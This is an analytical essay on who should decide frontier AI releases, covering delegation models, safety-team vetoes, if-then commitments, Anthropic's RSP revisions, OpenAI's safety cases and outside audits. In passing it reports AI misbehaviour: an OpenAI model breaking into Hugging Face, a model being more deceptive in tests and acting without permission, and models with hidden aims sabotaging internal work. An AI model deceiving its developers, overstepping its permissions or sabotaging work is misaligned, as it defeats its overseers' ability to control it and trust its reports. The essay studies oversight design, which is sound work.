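The comparison assumes that the team knows θ exactly, while the executive knows only that every value is equally likely. It also assumes that the team's bias is the same at every level of risk and that both sides know how large it is. An error toward caution is as bad for the executive as an equally large error toward laxity. The team cannot prove that its reports are true, and an executive who hands the decision to the team cannot take it back.

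The assumption about what the team knows is less plausible for rare harms. Suppose the team's tests are so uninformative that its best estimate of the risk always falls between 0.4 and 0.6. Perfect use of that information would reduce the executive's loss by 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, while a bias of 0.1 would still increase it by 0.010, so the executive should keep the decision. The same calculation applies if the executive already knows that the risk is between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because the model is a small update to an older one. The case for delegation is therefore strongest when a model is unfamiliar to the executive but the team can test it well.

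Once the team's choice has revealed the true risk, an executive may also be tempted to take the decision back and weaken the safeguards. A team that expects this will stop choosing honestly, and the problems of cheap talk return. Dessein found that superiors who keep a veto over a subordinate's choice are usually worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

He also found that the superior sometimes does best by delegating to an intermediary. Suppose the safety team has a bias of 0.3 and reports to an officer with a bias of 0.15, who makes the decision. The officer's preferences are closer to the team's than the executive's are, so the team can credibly use two categories instead of one. The executive's average loss is 0.043 from the imprecise advice plus 0.15² from the officer's bias, or about 0.066 in total. This is lower than the loss when the executive decides (0.083) or when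 the team does (0.090). A company with a very cautious safety team might therefore do best to give the decision to a moderately cautious officer.

### When the choice is yes or no

A veto usually concerns a yes-or-no choice, where the case for formal power is weaker. *Accept or Reject*, an economics paper on organisations that approve or turn down projects, found that a superior with no private information gets the same result from taking advice they cannot verify as from delegating the decision, because they follow the advice anyway. A superior who also has private information does better by taking advice than by delegating or requiring everyone to agree. Chief executives often have such information, for instance about customers or competitors.

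A veto matters when the executive would otherwise ignore the safety team's warning. Suppose the executive wants to hold back a model only if its risk is above 0.5, while the team, which has a bias of 0.3, wants to hold back any model with a risk above 0.2. If the executive is already sure the risk is below 0.6, a warning means that it is between 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4. That average is below the executive's threshold, so the executive would release the model, but a team with a veto would block it.

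That veto makes things worse by the executive's standards. But the company receives the revenue from a release while people outside it bear much of the danger, so the public may well want more caution than the executive does. Suppose the public's ideal safeguards are the same as those of a team with a bias of 0.1. In the earlier example with adjustable safeguards, the public then loses nothing if the team decides, and about 0.041 if the executive decides on the team's advice. Supporters of a veto usually rely on this argument, which is only as strong as their reasons for thinking that the team's preferences are closer to the public's than the executive's are.

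### Authority and the effort to find out

Dessein takes the team's knowledge as given. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole consider how hard people will work to acquire knowledge. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. Neither will choose at random, because some projects are disastrous. If the superior learns the answer, the superior picks the project. If only the subordinate learns it, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough.

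Suppose the executive works out the best safeguards alone with probability 0.6. The team works them out with probability *e*, but the effort reduces its payoff by *e*²/2. It gains 1 if the company adopts its favourite plan. If the executive has formal authority, the team's work matters only in the 40% of cases where the executive has learned nothing. The team therefore increases its effort until the loss from a little more, which is *e* per unit, equals the expected gain of 0.4 per unit, so *e* is 0.4.

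If the team has formal authority instead, it gets 1 when it works out its favourite plan. Otherwise it accepts the executive's plan if there is one, which happens with probability 0.6. If that plan suits the team half the time, the team can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Working out its favourite plan is therefore worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the team, and *e* rises to 0.7.

The executive gets a better-informed team but loses some control. Let α be the probability that the team's favourite plan also suits the executive, who gains 1 from a suitable plan. The executive's expected gain is

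- 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)α with the executive in charge
- 0.7α + (0.3 × 0.6) with the team in charge

Delegating the decision to the safety team is better for the executive only if α, the probability that the two sides agree once they know the facts, is above about 0.78. Above that level, the safety team's extra effort is worth the loss of control.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that an overloaded superior leaves real authority with subordinates. If the executive is so busy that their chance of working out the answer falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the team raises its effort to 0.9, even though the formal rules haven't changed. The team's proposal then determines the outcome in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), up from 16%.

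There is good reason to give a formal veto even to a team that already has this much influence. Executives choose where to focus their attention, and they will probably look hardest at the most valuable launches. The team would then lose its real authority when the commercial pressure is greatest.

The argument about effort applies less well to a veto than to full control. In the model, both sides get nothing if neither learns anything, because no project goes ahead. A cautious safety team may be fairly content with that outcome. If it can block a release by withholding approval, it has less reason to find out whether the danger is real. The product team then has more reason to collect evidence, although it may look mainly for evidence that favours the launch.

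### Joint approval at Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had staff write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below the thresholds, or a Safeguards Report arguing that its protections were good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination" on each. They had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

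This procedure put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat it as having crossed the threshold. If the required protections were not ready, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, the company had to withdraw the model.

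Anthropic did not say what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. The natural reading is that either could refuse, since both were responsible for the determination. However, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of either the officer or the chief executive. A chief executive who disliked the officer's answer might therefore have tried to reinterpret the rule.

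In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic left the decision with the same two people but changed much of the process around it.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What do staff submit? | A report on a model's capabilities or safeguards | A Risk Report, usually covering several models |
| Who approves it? | The chief executive and the officer | The chief executive and the officer |
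| When do they receive internal criticism? | "Likely" before high-stakes decisions, otherwise often afterwards | With the report, before they decide |
| When do the board and Trust learn of the decision? | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
| Must the board and Trust approve it? | No | Only if marginal risk plays a major role |

The newer procedure gives the two executives better information, because the criticism has to reach them in time. But the board and the Trust lose the guarantee of hearing about a decision before the company acts on it. Anthropic also no longer lists the officer's separate powers to demand full testing and limit training. The officer still approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which matters because Risk Reports appear only every three to six months.

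The board and the Trust each have a veto when *marginal risk*, the argument about other developers' models, plays a major role. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major", but the officer interprets the policy, so the executives may have some influence over whether the board gets its veto.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls these approvals "veto points" and counts them among the most important commitments. He thinks the policy still depends on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That is largely right, although the chief executive and the officer can only propose changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. The board has approved large changes before, including the move away from Anthropic's original commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

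Executives sometimes hold models back themselves. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Joint approval would face a harder test if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the officer refused.

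### A separate board for internal use

A company can take large risks with a model before it releases anything. Employees may use a new model to write code or run experiments, and a model with hidden aims could sabotage that work or tamper with the models that come after it. Stix and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for internal use between two groups:

1. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff tests the model for dangerous abilities, including the ability to deceive its developers. It puts technical limits on access and writes a report.
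2. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board reads the report, challenges its assumptions and consults outside experts if it is unsure. It then decides whether the company may use the model.
3. If the board agrees, it also writes the rules on which employees, and which AI systems, may use the model and for what.

After approval, the board could still review daily usage, audit permissions and order further assessments. Automatic controls could lock out users who break the rules. The company would choose the board's members from outside experts, who should have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. For models that raise national security concerns, the members could come from government agencies instead.

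This proposal denies the safety team the power to block a release. One advantage is that testers who also decide may defend their first conclusion, while a board has no earlier conclusion to defend. But the board would rely on a report from the company's own employees, much of which it could not check. The board resembles Dessein's intermediary, so it should work best if its members share enough of the testers' outlook that the testers report frankly.

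Anthropic has since adopted part of this idea. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally. Under the RSP, however, Anthropic's public deadline for analysing an unusually risky internal model is 30 days after it determines that it has deployed one. The Apollo proposal would require the board to approve such a model before any employee used it.

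### Too much caution

Critics of a safety veto expect it to block too many releases. In the yes-or-no example, a team with a bias of 0.3 blocks three models in ten that a fully informed executive would have released. Some of those models would have helped doctors or network defenders, but few people will blame the team for the lost benefits.

A company can address this by limiting the team's power. Suppose the team has a bias of 0.3 and the executive lets it demand any safeguards up to 0.7. When the risk is below 0.4, the team chooses its ideal level, which adds 0.4 × 0.3², or 0.036, to the executive's loss. For higher risks it chooses 0.7, the midpoint of the remaining range, which adds 0.6³/12, or 0.018. The total of 0.054 is well below the 0.083 from ignoring the team and the 0.090 from giving it full control. In practice, the team might be free to require more tests, stronger filters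 or a restricted release, but need the board's agreement to cancel a model.

Anthropic has a different worry about caution, which is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace for everyone. But this is a reason to accept more risk no matter who makes the decision. A company could also easily abuse this argument, so it makes sense that Anthropic requires extra approvals when relying on it.

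### Vetoes too costly to use

A veto may also fail because its holder is afraid to use it. Blocking a major launch could cost the company a lot of money and make the holder very unpopular with colleagues. Suppose these consequences deter the holder unless a model's risk exceeds the holder's limit by more than 0.2. A team with a bias of 0.1 has a limit of 0.4, so it would use the veto only when the risk is above 0.6. An executive who heard no objection would then release models with a risk between 0.5 and 0.6, which a fully informed executive would have held back.

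One remedy is to block a release by default until the officer signs off. The officer can then wait for better evidence, and colleagues who want the launch have to make the case for it. Anthropic did this in version 2.2 by requiring a positive showing of safety. Smaller powers also help, because an officer can ask for two more weeks of testing without ending a project. Neither remedy removes the pressure entirely, since everyone will still know that the officer is holding up the release.

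### Executives who choose the veto holder

A veto may not constrain a chief executive who can replace the person holding it. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Officer as a designated member of staff, but neither version of the policy specifies who appoints or dismisses the officer. An officer who expects to lose the job for blocking a release will probably block fewer of them, and a chief executive who makes the appointment could choose someone agreeable from the start.

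Supporters of a veto reply that the board should appoint the officer and have to approve any dismissal. The officer's independence then depends on who chooses the board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of directors, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. *Qui contrôle l'IA puissante*, by Dastin and Kerber of Reuters, reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on some matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This board's protection would give the officer real independence from the chief executive if the Trust used its power to choose directors willing to disagree with the founders.

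Even a formally independent body can lose its authority. Stix and colleagues concede that an external board is only as strong as its protection against people who could disband or overrule it, and cite the experience of OpenAI's previous board. Fixed terms and a duty to publish the reasons for a dismissal would make it harder, but not impossible, to remove board members.

### Ways around the review

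Product teams might avoid a safety team's veto by keeping their work away from that team. They could call a new model a minor update, split a large change into several small ones, or offer the model through a business partner with weaker safeguards. Employees could also start relying on a model internally before anyone has reviewed it.

Clear triggers make it harder to argue that a launch doesn't require review. Under version 2.2, Anthropic required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. It also required testing after six months of accumulated improvements, so small changes would eventually count. Staff had to document how a model would meet the ASL-3 standard on a partner's systems, and the officer reviewed major contracts. In version 3.4, the officer still reviews contracts, but the company decides whether to publish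 a separate analysis of a new model by judging whether the model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. That standard is more flexible and leaves more room to argue that a launch is exempt.

Technical controls are stronger than either kind of trigger. If the testing team controls access to a model, as the Apollo proposal recommends, a product team cannot launch it by choosing a convenient label. But a safety team with a veto also needs a way to confirm that the safeguards it approved are switched on. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, failed to run on its contractor platforms for almost a year.

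## The view that rules fixed in advance should replace judgement at launch

Some people would rather have the company settle most of the launch decision in advance by writing down which dangerous abilities matter, which safeguards each one requires, and what it will do if those safeguards are not ready. Otherwise, even a safety team with a veto has to judge each finished model, usually while colleagues are waiting to launch it.

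Such a rule usually takes the form of an *if-then commitment*. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must delay its launch until certain safeguards are in place. For example, a company might promise that if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, customers won't get access until classifiers are in place to screen every conversation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers' policies, most of which contain capability thresholds. METR noted in an earlier edition that the policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient.

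### Why decide in advance

The main advantage of fixing rules in advance is that people find it easier to agree on a strict standard a year or two before a launch, when no customers are waiting for the model and nobody knows how much revenue a delay would cost. By launch week, the same people have strong incentives to find the evidence of danger unconvincing.

A fixed rule also prevents executives from waiving the safeguards because a competitor has just released something, and the safety team from asking for more studies once the company has met the standard. The product team benefits because it learns early what it will have to build.

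There is some evidence that setting rules in advance works. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks seeking help with biological and chemical weapons better than they would have without the RSP. This took work from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's products, and other staff had to deal with false alarms, requests for exemptions and partners who offer the models on their own platforms. A public goal with the leadership's support made it harder for these teams to put the work off. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he is not a neutral judge because he helped develop the idea of RSPs.

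### How much discretion to leave

Economists have studied how far a superior should limit a subordinate who knows more. The standard works are Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano's *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991).

Suppose an executive announces in advance which safeguards the company will adopt for each level of risk the safety team might report. The executive can't check the report, so the team will report whatever level of risk leads to the safeguards it likes best. The schedule therefore has the same effect as letting the team choose freely from a list of permitted safeguards. To design a good rule, the executive only has to decide what to put on the list.

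In the numerical example, the executive wants safeguards of strength θ and the team wants θ + *b*. The team never chooses safeguards that are too weak for the executive, so the list needs no minimum. It needs a cap, *c*. The team chooses its ideal level when θ is below *c* − *b*, which costs the executive *b*² each time. For any higher risk, the team chooses the cap. The executive's average loss is

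(*c* − *b*)*b*² + ∫ (*c* − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from *c* − *b* to 1

which works out as

(*c* − *b*)*b*² + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

If the executive raises the cap slightly, the loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The best cap makes this zero, so 1 − *c* = *b*, or

*c* = 1 − *b*

Putting this back into the formula gives an average loss of

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

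The best cap applies when θ is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and the average risk in that range is 1 − *b*. So the executive sets the cap at the level they would choose if they knew only that the team wanted more than the rule allows.

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss if the team has full control | Loss when deciding on the team's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
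| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a small bias, the cap is barely better than full control, but it helps much more when *b* is 0.3. As the bias grows, the executive should leave the team less room. When *b* reaches 0.5, the team always wants at least the cap of 0.5, so it has no real choice and the company is following a fixed rule.

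These gains depend on the executive keeping the promise. As with full delegation, a team that expects the executive to weaken its chosen safeguards will stop choosing honestly. Companies can revise their own policies, and all twelve companies METR compared describe how they will do so, so the value of a commitment depends partly on how hard it is to change.

### A minimum for executives who are too lax

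The same reasoning applies to a board that thinks its executives are not cautious enough. Suppose the board wants safeguards of θ and the executives, who know θ, want only θ − *b*. A cap would be useless here, but the board can set a minimum, *m*. The executives choose the minimum when θ is below *m* + *b*, and their own ideal otherwise. The board's average loss is

[*m*³ + *b*³]/3 + (1 − *m* − *b*)*b*²

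Raising the minimum slightly changes this at a rate of *m*² − *b*², so the best minimum is

*m* = *b*

The board's average loss is again *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. With a bias of 0.3, for example, the board requires safeguards of at least 0.3 for every model, and its average loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054.

However, this minimum affects only the less dangerous models. When *b* is 0.3, the minimum changes the executives' choice only if the risk is below 0.6. If the risk is 0.9, they choose safeguards of 0.6, as they would without the rule. The board could raise the minimum enough to affect the more dangerous models, but that would also impose heavy safeguards on every harmless model.

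Capability thresholds are meant to solve this problem. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and a test reliably shows whether a model's risk is above or below 0.5. The board can then require at least 0.2 for models below the threshold and at least 0.7 for models above it. In each half of the range, the best minimum is the lower end plus *b*, for the same reason as before. The board's average loss falls from 0.029 to 0.019.

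Now suppose no such test exists, and the executives judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the true risk is 0.6, for example, they want safeguards of 0.4. They can choose 0.4 if they declare the model below the threshold, but must adopt 0.7 if they declare it above. Because they never gain from declaring a crossing, they never declare one, so the stricter minimum has no effect and the board's loss rises back to 0.029.

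If-then commitments work best when other people can check whether the condition has been met. They can check whether a security alert went unanswered, but not whether a model can replace scarce weapons specialists.

The "then" in an if-then rule can also leave the decision open. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's governance bodies review and approve a response plan. The threshold determines only when the company makes a decision.

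### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's RSP was the best-known set of if-then commitments, and it implied a promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready.

According to GovAI, the promise had an exception from the start. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to the second version, under which it might lower its own safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

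In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready in time | An implied pause | No implied pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified for two levels beyond current abilities | Specified for the next level only |
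| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | A commitment, subject to the exception | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | A duty to make an affirmative case that the risks are acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" |
| What competitors' behaviour can change | Anthropic starts high and may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts lower and may raise them |

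Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in use, and it committed to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. This commitment is close to the fixed minimum in the example. For more ambitious safeguards, Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" rather than hard commitments.

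Anthropic's main justification was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed them.

### Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds

Karnofsky has explained this second argument in detail, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He had worked full-time at the company since January 2025, mainly on the RSP, and had been pushing for the change since that February.

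Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require the company to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

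Staff therefore knew that declaring a crossing could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky also thought the public would gain little from it, because other developers would carry on. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that strong enough safeguards were on the way. He called this "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he didn't want its assessors to keep working under that pressure.

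He saw the same problem in the company's planning. The earlier ASL-3 goals had been demanding but achievable, and they gave people a reason to hurry. The next set seemed so remote that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came. He also worries that the RSP drew attention away from many duller security measures and towards a few prominent ones, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

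Karnofsky's other argument is about weak evidence. After the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, and he expects this ambiguity to recur and to last a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused at such a time, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

His solution was to separate the assessment from its consequences. Staff describe the current level of risk in a Risk Report, and their finding does not automatically stop the company's work, so they should have less reason to distort it.

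The first part of this account closely fits the model, in which executives who judge their own threshold never admit to crossing it. It is also plausible because some banks have understated their risks when honest reports would have forced them to hold more capital. But Karnofsky gives no example of the pressure changing an assessment's result. He was in a good position to notice the problem, though he was also defending a change for which he takes significant responsibility.

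### The critics' reply

Critics of the change say it removes protection where people need it most. Anthropic's higher thresholds were hard to meet because they applied to models that the company did not yet know how to make safe. A rule that requires only what the company can easily do will not stop it from building such a model.

They also deny that distorted assessments justify dropping the consequences. If executives are tempted to misjudge a threshold, the company could give that judgement to someone who gains nothing from the launch. In the example, this would bring back the stricter minimum. Karnofsky could answer that this would not address his other complaint, that an honest finding would have committed Anthropic to a pause he thinks would be a mistake.

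Critics also say that Anthropic broke a promise. Some recall its employees telling them that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise, and say that people chose careers partly on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Critics add that a rule does not commit a company if its leaders can change it whenever they disagree with the result.

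Karnofsky replies that the revision took about a year of hard work. A rule that takes that long to change gives some protection against the pressure of a launch week, when executives are most likely to decide rashly. But leaders whose goals have changed lastingly have time to revise the rule, and those who expect a threshold to become inconvenient can start early.

GovAI's assessment is more favourable to Anthropic. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote it and speak only for themselves, were initially rather negative. They still believe that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting to high risk will not provoke the same reaction as one that breaks a promise to pause. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they compare the three options it had:

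- It could keep the commitment and actually pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk.
- It could drop the commitment and explain why.

Williams and Freund prefer the last of these because they would rather a company be honest about constraints than make commitments it won't follow. They think Anthropic could have kept more fixed rules that placed little burden on it, such as requiring board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level, or setting a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

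Their comparison is persuasive if Anthropic would not have paused, but less so if a public promise would have made a pause even slightly more likely, because a pause matters most in the rare cases where the danger is greatest.

The argument from competition would also weaken if several developers accepted the same thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

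### Costly thresholds at OpenAI

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI's conduct that summer partly tested this prediction. On 7 August, it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Later that month, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

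OpenAI admitted that it might have crossed a threshold that carried demanding new requirements. This admission was easier to make than the one Karnofsky feared, because OpenAI's model had just broken into Hugging Face, which made the danger hard to deny, and because the company could meet the requirements with a few weeks or months of engineering. This supports Karnofsky's view that demanding but achievable rules work better than rules that seem to require a pause of several years.

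OpenAI also held back a model without relying on a threshold fixed in advance. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated this as a normal product decision. People who favour fixed rules have to accept that judgement at launch sometimes leads to caution too.

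### Dangers that nobody listed

A rule fixed in advance covers only the dangers its writers thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios and their early warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because advanced AI may do things nobody could have expected. It would have developers estimate the total risk of an approach and halt if that risk exceeded the expected benefits.

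Anthropic's own list illustrates the problem. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations, which it had previously monitored without making them a formal category. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Five months later, an AI model's break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its most important training. The incident was not a catastrophe, so Anthropic may still have been right, but it shows how quickly a risk treated as minor can become urgent.

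MIRI's alternative, an estimate of total risk, would cover unexpected dangers. But such an estimate is a judgement that nobody can check, so a company that relied on it would lose most of the benefit of having a rule.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, doubts that better rules are enough. After leaving the company, he wrote that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

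### Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed

One way to cover unlisted dangers is to replace the list with a requirement that whoever wants to train or release a model show that it is safe enough. If they can't, the company waits. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

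The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that half of a company's models are too dangerous to release, and that tests settle the question for 60% of models. Half of the remaining 40% are safe. The company wrongly holds back 20% of its models if the product team has to prove safety, and wrongly releases 20% if the safety team has to prove danger. If a wrongful release does ten times as much harm as a wrongful delay, requiring proof of danger does ten times as much harm as requiring proof of safety.

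Putting the burden of proof on the product team also encourages it to share what it knows. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why. Suppose a team can prove its score on a test that runs from 1 to 10, where higher is safer. If reviewers assume that a silent team has an average score, a team with an 8 will want to reveal it. The reviewers then know that silence means a lower score, so a team with a 5 will reveal its score too. This continues until only a team with the worst score has nothing to gain by revealing it.

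This works only if the team can prove its score and the reviewers know that it has one. A team may honestly have no strong evidence either way, and much of a risk assessment is opinion that nobody can prove. Reviewers who assume the worst would then hold back many safe models, but making allowances would let the team hide bad results.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs and called them an "aspirational north star". It conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

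卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps that OpenAI wants its staff to follow:

1. The training team argues that the run will be safe. It has to cover how it trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model from other systems, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
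3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, staff have a set time to acknowledge each high-priority alert. If they miss the deadline, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

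The senior leader responsible for a run also answers for the safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. This could offset some of the pressure to finish quickly if the reviews reward people for finding problems as well as avoiding them.

The proposal's automatic pause is a true if-then rule, with a trigger that a computer can check. Its safety case requires judgement, but earlier than launch, when the company has usually spent less on the model and has fewer customers waiting for it.

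### Who decides whether the case is good enough

Someone has to decide whether a company has met its burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Reviewers must still decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the same question executives face at launch.

OpenAI's proposal calls for joint approval. The head of safety can stop a training run, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not give the Safety Advisory Group the power to stop a release. The chief executive keeps the final say over releases but is not one of the named reviewers. Even so, the chief executive presumably has some influence over who holds these senior posts, so the head of safety may be reluctant to use the veto for fear of losing the job.

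Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no level of management could approve a run alone. He considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts that even full compliance would make a convincing case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries, among other things, that staff would still work through a list of known risks. A safety case can therefore have the same weakness as an if-then rule if its writers answer only the objections they expect.

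OpenAI has since adopted at least part of the proposal. In November 2026, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. It also said that frontier training should be done without live internet access, given the current state of its monitoring and security. The internet restriction is a simple rule that staff can check, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how dangerous the model is.

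OpenAI has not said whether the senior leaders' vetoes are in force, or whether a safety case has ever failed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company dismissed three safety employees in October, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety cases programme. Transluce, one of the outside groups now working with OpenAI, will see some of the safety case documentation during a six-week assessment, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

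## The view that outsiders should check the assessment

Vetoes, thresholds and safety cases can all leave a company judging its own evidence. Some people would let the company decide but want someone with no stake in the launch to examine the evidence first, much as accountants examine a company's books before investors rely on them.

An outside check can catch mistakes, and it can also change what the assessment's writers say, because they know somebody will check it. Supporters disagree about whether the checker should be able to stop a release. If the checker can only publish an opinion, the decision stays with whoever held it before, so this view is compatible with any of the others.

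### Why provable evidence changes what people report

A team reports differently when it can prove its evidence, because reviewers then treat silence as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom showed. In the numerical example, suppose a product team has a test result that reveals the risk θ. The team can show or withhold the result but can't fake it, and it always wants the lightest safeguards it can get. If the executive knows that the result exists, they will infer from silence that the risk is the worst possible, however biased the team is.

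Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) how people can still get away with silence. The executive may not know whether the team has a result at all, so a team with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. Let *q* be the probability that the team has a result, and *t* the highest risk it will reveal. A team whose risk is exactly *t* must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so *t* has to equal the average risk of the silent teams:

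*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *t*²)/2] / (1 − *qt*)

This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, which gives

*t* = [1 − √(1 − *q*)]/*q*

If *q* is 0.75, *t* is 2/3, so teams hide the worst third of their results. When a team reports nothing, the executive sets safeguards at about 0.67, which is much too weak for a model with a risk of 0.95 and stricter than the 0.5 that an honest team with no result deserves. The executive's average loss is 0.037, compared with 0.021 if every team with a result showed it.

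An outsider can fix this without understanding the results, by going through the test logs and confirming which tests took place. Readers can then once again treat a developer's silence about a test's result as a sign that the result was bad. Anthropic similarly promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report. But a redaction might hide a trade secret instead of bad news, so readers can't safely assume the worst.

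Checks also take money and time. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend studied a lender who must pay for an audit to find out what a borrower earned. The best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only the borrowers who claim they can't afford it.

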